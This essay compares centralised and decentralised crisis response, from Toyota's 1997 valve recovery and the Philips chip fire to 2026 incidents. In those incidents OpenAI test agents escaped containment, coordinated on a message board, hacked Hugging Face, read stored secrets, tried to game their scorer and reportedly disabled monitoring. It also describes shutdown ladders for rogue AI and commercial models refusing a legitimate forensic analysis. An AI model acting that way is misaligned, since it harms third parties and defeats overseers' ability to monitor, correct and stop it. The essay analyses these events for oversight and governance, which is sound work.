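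Toyota's plants began to reopen on Thursday. *Self-Organization and Clustered Control in the Toyota Group* (Nishiguchi and Beaudet, 1997) reconstructs the recovery from interviews at six of the companies involved. Aisin set up an emergency unit at 5:30 a.m., while its production lines were still burning, and soon asked other companies to make the valves. Sixty-two agreed to help. Most had never made the valve, and one was a sewing-machine manufacturer that had never made car parts. About 150 more companies helped indirectly, many by finding machinery and tools.

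Aisin could tell the other companies little about how to make the valve. It began faxing out drawings on Sunday, but these left out details that a newcomer needed, and its engineers mainly knew how to make the valve on the machines that had burned. They were also hard to reach, even after the company added 550 phones. On the first evening, someone told a manager at Taiho, which makes engine bearings, that the main problem was a different part. If every company had needed Aisin's instructions at each step, its switchboard would have become a bottleneck. Instead, the companies worked out their own methods on general-purpose machines. Taiho used two drills where Toyota used one, and a supplier with six employees made its own.

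Koritsu Sangyo, an Aisin supplier with 320 employees, delivered the first prototype on Monday. Denso, the largest supplier in Toyota's group, with 56,500 employees, delivered its first on Wednesday. By the following Monday, all the group's assembly plants were open and making about 90% of the vehicles planned.

Improvisation was quick partly because every company's output counted towards the total. About 70 companies made valves, so they had to average fewer than 500 a day each to replace Aisin's 32,500, and none had to wait for the slowest. The companies chose their own methods, but because a badly made brake valve could kill someone, Aisin had to approve each company's prototype before full production, and every valve came back to Aisin for final assembly and inspection.

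Aisin held meetings where companies shared solutions. Denso's engineers adapted the drawings for ordinary machine tools, and Aisin passed their changes on. Companies could refuse changes that didn't suit their equipment, and Taiho turned down five out of six.

### What the suppliers already shared

Toyota gave few direct orders during the recovery, but it had spent years preparing its suppliers to work this way. It had sent them free consultants and brought them together in study groups, so they had learned similar ways of solving problems. Koritsu's junior managers had trained at Aisin and needed little explanation. Toyota also lent Aisin at least 300 staff for the first three weeks.

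Companies started work without agreeing who would pay. Aisin later reimbursed their direct costs, and Toyota gave its main suppliers a bonus equal to 1% of their sales to Toyota that quarter, more than 15 billion yen in total. Nishiguchi and Beaudet see this as evidence of trust but acknowledge that suppliers had little choice. A company that refused to help might have lost future orders, and most suppliers were losing millions of yen every day that Toyota's plants stayed shut. Companies without such a powerful common customer might have spent the first week negotiating.

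A larger stock would also have helped. Two more days' supply would have been 65,000 valves, worth at most about 91 million yen, while the shutdown and recovery cost an estimated 20 to 30 billion yen. Isuzu, which had five days' stock and could switch to models that didn't need the valve, was unaffected. But nobody knew in advance which of a car's more than 30,000 parts would run out.

The six companies interviewed had all taken part in a successful recovery, so the study can't show how a more centralised group would have done. A fire three years later allows a better comparison, because two rival companies lost the same supplier on the same day.

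### Nokia, Ericsson and the Philips fire

On 17 March 2000, lightning struck a power line in New Mexico, and a fire broke out at a Philips chip plant in Albuquerque. Staff put it out within ten minutes, but smoke and water contaminated millions of mobile phone chips. Nokia, in Finland, and Ericsson, in Sweden, together received 40% of the plant's shipments.

*The Spider's Strategy* (Mukherjee, 2008), which draws partly on interviews with Nokia's executives, describes what followed. A production planner at a Nokia plant near Helsinki noticed that some routine information from Philips was missing. He told the plant's purchasing manager, and they alerted Tapio Markki, who was in charge of buying components. On 20 March Philips told its customers to expect about a week's disruption. Markki, who had once worked for a chip company, knew the clean-up would take longer and told his superiors. Nokia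 began checking the five affected parts every day instead of once a week. On 31 March Philips admitted that it needed more time, and its plant was out of action for six weeks in total.

Nokia set up three teams. Pertti Korhonen, the senior vice president for operations, led the first. With the support of Nokia's chief executive, it pressed Philips for help, and Philips rearranged production in factories as far away as Shanghai. The second team redesigned some chips so that other plants could make them. The third looked for other manufacturers, and two existing suppliers responded within five days.

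Ericsson had received the same call from Philips and believed it. Accounts differ about where in the company the news was delayed. Walker and Wilson (2012), in *Nokia's Supply Chain Management*, blame a low-level technician who didn't tell any supervisors until early April. According to Mukherjee, Ericsson understood the seriousness of the problem by the end of March, but the head of its phone division wasn't involved until early April. In both accounts, Nokia's senior managers had a head start of a week or more, and by then Ericsson had few options left.

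Nokia's response to the fire is good evidence for a strong centre. A purchasing manager couldn't have persuaded Philips to rearrange its factories or ordered Nokia's engineers to redesign chips. But the centre could act early only because junior employees reported a small anomaly and their superiors listened. Nokia had spent five years building these routines, and Korhonen later described the fire as "business as usual".

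The fire alone did not drive Ericsson out of the phone business, which it merged with Sony's in 2001, though people often tell the story that way. In July 2000 Ericsson expected the fire and component shortages to reduce its annual earnings by $333–445 million, between a fifth and just over a quarter of the $1.68 billion that, according to Mukherjee, its phone division lost that year. Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones*, part of a company history, gives a larger loss of 24 billion Swedish kronor, half of it restructuring costs. It estimates that Ericsson lost 7 million phones to the shortage, but it also says the board wanted better battery life and more attention to what customers liked.

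Nokia may also have started in a better position. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Risk to Avoid Supply-Chain Breakdown* credits Nokia's use of several suppliers as well as its speed. Ericsson had decided a few years earlier to buy key components from a single source, according to the blog post *Ericsson versus Nokia* (2008). Faster reporting would have helped Ericsson less if it had nowhere else to buy chips.

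Ericsson probably lost some of what Nokia gained. Chip makers were working at full capacity in 2000, so the chips Nokia secured were often unavailable to anyone else. Nokia's speed therefore increased its own sales more than the world's supply of phones. Stopping a dangerous AI training run quickly, by contrast, protects everyone.

Nokia's managers were less alert to slower threats. The company's market value fell from $156 billion in October 2007 to $7.5 billion in June 2012, and few insiders had expected the decline, according to INSEAD's *The Nokia Story* (2025).

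### Ericsson's emergency team

After the fire, Ericsson built a central system for handling supply problems. *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* (Norrman and Wieland, 2020) describes how it worked when an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan on 11 March 2011. A team of about ten people from different departments met a little over two hours later. Using a database that linked components to suppliers' factories, they identified the critical suppliers within another two hours. By the next afternoon they had mapped all 37 suppliers they had to check, with about 104 plants and 4,200 components. Over the following months Ericsson roughly met its production plan, except for one week about two and a half months after the earthquake.

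The team could work from Stockholm because suppliers had already provided much of the local knowledge it needed. Even so, Ericsson sent three people to Japan on the first day. It later found that the database covered the parts that went into its products but not the consumables that suppliers used to make those parts, which could also run out.

Ericsson had also let its readiness decline between 2002 and 2007, when it had few serious incidents, key staff retired, and the concern about risk that followed the Albuquerque fire gradually faded. Any central emergency body that is rarely needed faces this problem. Nishiguchi and Beaudet argue that Toyota's suppliers stayed in practice because just-in-time production turned small faults into urgent problems.

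### Plant managers in the Great Recession

Two fires are too few to show which structure usually does better. In *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2021) studied a much larger sample of companies during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. They found that in the hardest-hit industries, companies that had left more decisions to plant managers did better.

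Executives have long disagreed about whether to centralize control during a sudden shock. When the depression of 1920–21 hit DuPont, one senior manager called for a "dictator" to deal with it, while another wanted each product division to adapt to its own market. After months of argument and worsening results, the company chose to let the divisions adapt separately.

Aghion and colleagues set out the trade-off in a simple model. Head office wants profit. The plant manager knows more about the plant but may have other aims, such as avoiding layoffs. The gain from centralising is

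P × (1 − α) × k − C

where α is the chance that the manager's preferred choice is also the most profitable, k is the cost when it isn't, P is the chance that head office can detect a bad choice from the plant's results and correct it, and C is the cost of monitoring.

Suppose a manager would choose badly 30% of the time, each bad choice costs $10 million, and head office would catch 80% of them if it spent $1 million on monitoring. Centralising would gain $1.4 million on average (0.8 × 0.3 × $10 million − $1 million). If a crisis doubles the cost of a bad choice, the gain rises to $3.8 million, which is the usual argument for taking control. But a crisis also makes results harder to interpret, because sales may fall however well a manager chooses. If head office could catch only 10% of bad choices, centralising would lose $0.4 million on average, even at the doubled cost per bad choice.

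To find out which effect was stronger, Aghion and colleagues needed to know who made decisions before the recession. In 2006 interviewers telephoned plant managers at medium-sized manufacturers in ten countries and asked how much a manager could invest without head office's permission, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing. The managers didn't know the interviewers were scoring their answers, and the interviewers didn't know how well the companies were doing. A US Census Bureau survey asked similar questions by post. The main comparisons used 1,330 companies from the first survey and about 8,800 American plants from the second.

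In industries where exports fell, sales dropped by 11.8% a year at the more centralised companies and by 8.2% at the more decentralised ones. If both kinds of company started with annual sales of $100 million, the decentralised one would be selling $8–9 million more a year after three years. The gap among American plants was almost the same, at 3.5 percentage points a year. In industries where exports held up, there was practically no difference between the two groups.

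Local knowledge seems to explain much of the advantage. Delegation helped most in industries where the range of products was changing fastest. Delegating decisions about products and sales, where a manager's knowledge of customers is useful, also mattered more than delegating decisions about hiring and investment.

### How far to trust the result

Nobody assigned companies to be centralised or decentralised at random, so some other feature of the decentralised ones could have protected them. Several checks make this less likely. The two groups had grown at similar rates before the recession, and the gap closed after about five years. The result also held when Aghion and colleagues compared plants within the same company, which rules out many differences between companies as the explanation. However, the American survey took place in 2010 and relied on managers to remember who had made decisions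 in 2005.

The effects of trust are hard to separate from those of delegation. Bloom and two co-authors (2012) argue that chief executives delegate more where trust is high, because they can rely on plant managers to solve problems rather than, say, steal from the company. Aghion and colleagues found that companies in high-trust regions did better in the downturn, but they accept that trust may have helped in ways other than through delegation. A company that delegated without that trust might therefore gain less, as might one that copied Toyota's loose control without its years of work with suppliers.

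The result is based on sales over three years, so it can't show how quickly anyone reacted to a particular danger. Decentralised companies may also have taken some sales from centralised rivals, in which case the whole economy gained less than the comparison suggests. Aghion and colleagues don't claim that decentralisation is always best.

Research on the pandemic suggests that the quality of management matters as well as its structure. Lamorgese, Linarello and colleagues (2024), in *Management practices and resilience to shocks*, studied how Italian companies coped with Covid-19. In the working-paper version, companies that scored one standard deviation higher on practices such as monitoring and setting targets expected a 30% smaller drop in sales over the next year. The study didn't measure delegation, and expected sales may differ from actual ones. By contrast, Aghion and colleagues found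 weak signs that well-managed companies had less of an advantage in the Great Recession than in good times.

### What to decide centrally

A company most needs central management when its parts depend on the same scarce resource. If Nokia's plants had each tried to buy chips, they would have bid against one another, and none could have negotiated with Philips as an equal. In the recession, by contrast, each plant had its own products and customers, so one manager could usually change a product without waiting for the others.

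The economists Oskar Lange and Friedrich Hayek had a similar argument about whole economies in the 1930s and 1940s. Lange thought a central planner could coordinate better than a market, while Hayek thought no planner could gather all the local knowledge it would need. Ericsson's database suggests that a centre can gather some of this knowledge in advance if it knows what to ask, and AI may make that easier. Such a database would have helped Aisin less, because its helpers needed to know how to make a valve on machines that nobody had used for that.

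How freely people can experiment also depends on how far a mistake can spread. A plant manager who launches a bad product mostly harms that plant's sales, so head office can let managers experiment. Toyota's suppliers could likewise experiment with drills because a ruined valve cost about a thousand yen. But once a faulty valve was in a car, the driver would suffer the consequences, so Aisin inspected every valve.

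## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task with little human direction. OpenAI could have ended the attack at any moment by stopping the test, but it didn't know about the attack. Hugging Face found the agents and cut them off without knowing whose they were.

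The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the full extent of its models' abilities, and tried to keep the agents off the internet. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. Many of the dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report, so the account of OpenAI's response relies largely on what the company itself reported.

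### The signs before July

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note on an internal OpenAI server, asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. By 26 May some agents had used the server to reach the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and the internet access. The news doesn't seem to have spread widely, because in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board.

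On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

A week later the agents overloaded the server, and it failed. On 5 July responders discovered that the agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline that day and had a rebuilt version running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. Testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again a few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July.

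The repair was quick, but it only closed particular holes in the server and did not change the agents' behaviour. For the same reason, a short halt on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. The outage interrupted testing for two or three days, and the agents escaped again soon afterwards. A halt would have helped only if somebody had used the time to find out why the agents were working together. Still, it would have caused little disruption, since OpenAI could restart an evaluation at any time.

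### From the break-in to the shutdown

Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The agents spent the first two days preparing, partly on other companies' systems. They first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI, and ran their first command there that afternoon. The last action came on Monday, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents were therefore in Hugging Face's systems for about 58 hours. Some accounts describe an attack of two and a half days and others one of more than four, probably because only the latter include the preparation.

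Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, cancelled stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It also rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attackers had reached its data.

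At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert. Agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen them, which is how OpenAI learned it was the source of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The two companies also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server in Hugging Face's evidence. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

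| Actor | Step | Date | Days after 9 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Cuts off the intruders | 13 July | 4 |
| Hugging Face | Tells the public | 16 July | 7 |
| OpenAI | Begins stopping the test | 19 July | 10 |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Link the two cases | 20 July | 11 |
| OpenAI | Reports the research model's family shut down | 23 July | 14 |
| OpenAI | Stops all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | 25 July | 16 |
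| OpenAI | Shuts down a version it had missed | 29 July | 20 |
| METR and Redwood Research | Begin work at OpenAI's offices | 29 July | 20 |
| METR and Redwood Research | Publish their findings | 26 August | 48 |
| California's attorney general | Serves a subpoena | 30 September | 83 |
| California's attorney general | Sues OpenAI | 16 November | 130 |

Counting from 9 July understates OpenAI's response time. OpenAI began the July halt 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access through the server on 26 May, and 22 days after the June alert. Counting from 9 July also slightly overstates Hugging Face's response time, because the agents hadn't yet entered its systems.

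Congress could hardly have passed a law in time to stop the attack. In 2008 it approved the bank rescue in 13 days, which was very fast for legislation. At that pace, a bill it received on the day of Hugging Face's announcement would have passed on 29 July, the day OpenAI shut down the version that OpenAI had missed.

### How AI helped the victim, and how safety limits got in the way

Hugging Face credits AI with helping it notice the intrusion. Its security systems produce far more signals than staff can read, so it uses a language model to sort them. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), connecting several of these signals revealed the attack.

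However, according to noze's summary of the later technical timeline, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but Hugging Face didn't prioritize the alerts enough or put them together in time. The break-in also happened over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Investigators had to examine more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. They first tried leading commercial models, but these refused because the logs contained many real attack commands and the models' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, these models included Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run on their own computers), and completed in hours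 an analysis that would normally take days.

The refusals probably delayed the investigation more than they delayed cutting off the attack, since the log ran to the end of the attack. But refusals could do more harm while an attack is still spreading. Hugging Face doesn't oppose safety limits on commercial models, but it advises other companies to choose a model they can run themselves and test it before they need it. AI companies could also approve trusted defenders in advance.

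If a central authority had required the same filter on every model, Hugging Face would have had to work more slowly or wait for an exemption. This is a modest argument for having several suppliers with different rules. But the authority could have arranged exemptions beforehand, and attackers can also use a model that refuses nobody.

### Could a central authority have stopped it sooner?

Hugging Face acted first and needed nobody's consent to cut off OpenAI's agents, but only OpenAI could stop them running. Cutting them off protected only Hugging Face, just as an aviation regulator could ban the 737 MAX only from its own airspace. The agents were still running six days later. They had also broken into an application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company, and used somebody's account on another service to store stolen data.

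Hugging Face's cut-off may have been less decisive than it looks, because the attack was already slowing. The agents were busiest on 11 July, when they carried out about 44% of the recorded actions. By the next morning many of their runs had ended, including those of every agent that investigators identified as a central coordinator. Nobody outside OpenAI has established why. Recorded actions fell by about half on 12 July, but the attack had not ended on its own, as agents were still copying Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July.

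OpenAI had far more information than Hugging Face. It needed no outsider's permission to stop its own test, so this case gives little support to the idea that many deciders cause delay. Its responders began the halt less than six hours after they took the July alert seriously. Deciding faster that day could have saved those hours, but a better decision on 27 June might have saved 22 days.

A central authority might have made a better decision than OpenAI. It would have had less reason to keep the test going, and it could have set a rule in advance that any unauthorised internet access stops a run. But it would have needed to know about the danger, and OpenAI's own incident leaders couldn't have reported the message board because they didn't know about it. Regulators also don't always act on dangers they know about. The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after its own staff had estimated 15 future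 crashes.

A central office could have been more useful for comparing reports. By 5 July OpenAI knew its agents had taken over an internal server, and by 13 July Hugging Face knew somebody was inside its network. An office that received prompt reports from both might have linked them on 14 July instead of 20 July, if Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server in its logs. That could have prevented the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July, but it would have come too late to protect Hugging Face.

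The companies could have saved several of those days without any new authority. On 17 July OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its data. If it had also asked whether its own agents might be responsible, the companies could have compared their evidence three days sooner. Law enforcement had known of the attack since 16 July at the latest, but the companies found the source by comparing their evidence.

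OpenAI's remedy is more central control within the company. Recognising this kind of danger takes knowledge from several teams, including security, safety and alignment. OpenAI plans to specify who can pause a run and when staff must escalate a warning. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically if on-call staff don't answer an alert quickly. Advocates of unified command can fairly cite these changes. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed, Federal Reserve examiners were similarly unsure who could decide.

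OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring, which examines the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and the alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A victim's separate security system is therefore valuable even when the developer's system has access to more information.

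Shutting down the model was also difficult. After OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole model family, it took six more days to find and stop a version it had missed. A regulator that ordered an immediate shutdown would have depended on OpenAI to know where all the copies were.

### What the investigators added

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, arrived too late to limit the attack. OpenAI invited three of their researchers to its offices for six days over three visits. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

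Wijk and colleagues also corrected Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. They found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and knowing the right answer wouldn't have been enough if the scorer checked how they had obtained it. A company that responded by locking away the answers would therefore have missed much of the problem.

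This was a valuable correction, but the investigation had limits. The researchers didn't examine OpenAI's response, so they don't judge the decision of 27 June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

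California could demand information that the researchers had to request. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

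California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by giving his office little beyond public material and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports and the stronger safeguards that followed the attack.

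The lawsuit asks for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more, but the state didn't ask for one until more than four months after the break-in.

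The two sides disagree about how OpenAI discovered the problem. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI's technical report says the company received an internal alert and began a halt on 19 July, the day before the companies linked their cases. Neither version explains the warnings of May and June, and the lawsuit may force OpenAI to explain under oath why it let the tests continue.

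## Who can stop a frontier AI model, and how quickly

In July 2026 OpenAI could stop its own agents because it controlled both the model and the computers running it. Anyone else trying to stop a frontier model would have to go through the companies around it, such as the cloud provider that rents out the computers or the utility that supplies the electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, arranges the options as a ladder of six steps. The last step is cutting the power to an AI system that has escaped control, which neither federal nor state officials in the United States could currently do both quickly and legally, according to the paper.

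### What there is to stop

A training run is the easiest thing to stop. One developer normally controls it, no customers depend on it, and engineers can usually restart it from a saved copy.

A hosted model, which customers reach over the internet, is harder to stop. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that large models run in data centres around the world, which engineers design to have no single point of failure. This design keeps a service running when one building loses power, but it also makes the service harder to shut down deliberately. The developer may not control all of the data centres. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, as Colgan and colleagues point out, so the places that could run one are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than those that could train one.

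Some developers license a closed model to another company, which runs it on its own or rented machines. The developer may then have a contract with that company but no way to shut the model down itself.

Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. The developer can take down the original file, but each copy has its own operator. Stopping them all would require every operator to act, as patching Log4j did, but here some would refuse. The ladder is therefore most useful for models that only a few companies can run.

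### The six steps

Colgan and colleagues supply the actors and weaknesses in this table. The first and third times come from OpenAI.

| Step | Who acts | How quickly | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice the problem | Developer, or the company using the model | About 12 minutes in a September 2026 case | The model hides its activity, or nobody is watching carefully |
| 2. Disconnect the model and cancel its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Quickly, for credentials that staff know about | It has others that nobody knows about |
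| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Within 35 seconds of a decision | Copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the machines | Data-centre operator | Quickly if the operator agrees, more slowly if a court must order it | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the site | Carriers, internet exchanges, shared data centres | As long as the slowest of them takes | One missed connection is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
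| 6. Cut the electricity | Utility, grid operator, government | No quick legal route | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on a medium-sized danger, because in a civilisational emergency officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles. In their example, a mid-sized company licenses a closed model, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing. It also creates new credentials under the company's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what to cancel. The model's developer can't help, because the licence gave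 it no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

The cloud provider or data-centre operator could still switch off the machines. But it would see a verified customer that pays its bills and says nothing is wrong, and it might fear a lawsuit. A court could order it to act. Colgan and colleagues think this is the realistic route when companies won't act voluntarily, though a slow one. American judges can issue a temporary order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. But somebody must first work out which building the agent is in and gather enough evidence to convince a judge, which may take longer than the hearing.

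Disconnecting the building from outside would take the cooperation of many private companies. All of them would have to comply, because the agent could keep working through any connection that remained. If the building had ten connections, each run by a different carrier with an independent 95% chance of complying within a day, there would be only about a 60% chance that all ten complied in time.

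Data centres can keep running through a power cut because they have backup power on site, and they did so in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Officials would probably have to enter the building to stop the backup supply, and once inside they could switch off the machines directly. A power cut would also affect every other customer in a shared data centre. Colgan and colleagues call it the least precise and most expensive step, and at best a weak backstop.

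None of these steps works against an agent that can move faster than people can find it. If officials needed three days to find and shut down each site, and the agent needed one day to set up a new one, the agent would stay ahead. Colgan and colleagues accept that some agents seem able to move to almost any device, and limit their analysis to agents that can't do so quickly.

A capable AI system could make the six steps fail together, even though they may seem to offer a lot of protection, as the five independent actors did in the earlier example. It might deceive the people who would order a shutdown, take over the computers that would carry it out, or falsify the monitoring so that nobody gives the order. Colgan and colleagues conclude that a simultaneous failure would be deliberate, because an adversarial system would try to arrange it.

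The ladder gives some support to both sides. Several companies can act on their own, and an operator needs no federal approval to shut down its own machines. But each controls only its own part, and nobody is required to track where every copy of the model is. A central authority could do that, and it could settle in advance who must obey a shutdown order. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

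### Two and a half hours in September

The best-measured shutdown took place where the developer controlled everything. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model was working on an information-search task in a sandbox, a closed environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, the model discovered that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses.

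According to Stan, citing OpenAI's incident report, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

The agent had access for about two hours and 40 minutes. Noticing took 12 minutes and reporting took three, so deciding and acting took about 90% of the time. In July, by contrast, most of the delay came before OpenAI took the danger seriously, but monitoring improved greatly over the next two months.

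OpenAI had announced stricter rules a month earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under OpenAI's wording, people have to make the pause, although The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* makes it sound automatic by describing a run that stops if staff can't clear the alert in time. If the rule applied to the September alert, the run continued for about five times as long as it should have.

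The rule is good on paper. Like a stock market's circuit breaker, it doesn't require anyone to prove that the danger is real before stopping. But a circuit breaker trips automatically, while this rule depends on employees remembering it, even when they are tired. The staff on call may have doubted that the alert was serious, or they may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked. Firmer rules would help with the first problem, but the second calls for a more reliable switch and a clear signal that the model has stopped.

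The consequences seem to have been small, since the agent was asking a chatbot for help with a research question. However, Kahn notes that more may have happened. Transluce, an independent research company, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

### How Control Room works

By November, OpenAI had installed a central switch for stopping or pausing jobs on its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. OpenAI says the system halts output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

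According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, separate monitoring models examine what a model is thinking and doing. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't. This also stops reinforcement learning, the usual form of training for agents, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking at every request. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

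If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until it is working again, which engineers call failing closed. Control Room is therefore a single point of failure for OpenAI's research, but its failure stops the models instead of releasing them. A fault would mostly waste researchers' time, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file stopped hospitals. An agent that attacked Control Room crudely would only stop itself, though a cleverer one might forge a permission.

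OpenAI's figures suggest where the remaining delay will be. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring picking up suspicious activity, and then allows staff another 30 minutes to clear it. With 35 seconds for the switch, the total is just over an hour, and the switch takes about 1% of it. The September run shows how much would depend on the decision:

| When someone orders the stop | Total time with Control Room | Actual time |
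|---|---|---|
| When staff acknowledge the alert | About 16 minutes | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| When the 30 minutes run out | About 43 minutes | About 2 hours 40 minutes |
| Two and a half hours after the alert | About 2 hours 40 minutes | About 2 hours 40 minutes |

A few minutes can matter when agents act quickly. On the busiest day of the July attack, the agents carried out about five recorded actions a minute. At that rate, they would take three more actions in 35 seconds and about 800 in two and a half hours.

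Control Room can't undo what an agent has already done, and it can't stop an ordinary program the agent has started on somebody else's computer. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. The models that customers use run on a separate, more centralised system, where OpenAI says it already has ways to withdraw a model and deal with emergencies. So the 35-second figure applies to research jobs, which are the easiest kind to stop.

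### OpenAI's two pauses

Stopping a whole research programme, which OpenAI has done twice, disrupts much more work than stopping one job. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Kahn dates the pause to late July, after OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

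The second pause, which followed the September incident, was broader and covered training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further with simulated attacks. It abandoned training of the model involved and planned to start again with better alignment. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

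OpenAI had learned to respond faster by then. In July, 16 days passed between the start of the attack and the company's decision to stop all use of the research model. In September, it began the pause on the day of the incident. No outside authority ordered either pause, though public criticism and the threat of legal action may have helped. Pausing also has limits. The first pause gave OpenAI two weeks to improve its sandboxes, but an agent escaped from one about a month after the company announced the improvements.

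On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Runs had previously continued by default. Under the proposal, a run would stop unless somebody could justify continuing it, so indecision would no longer prolong the danger. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power stations.

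### What a pause costs

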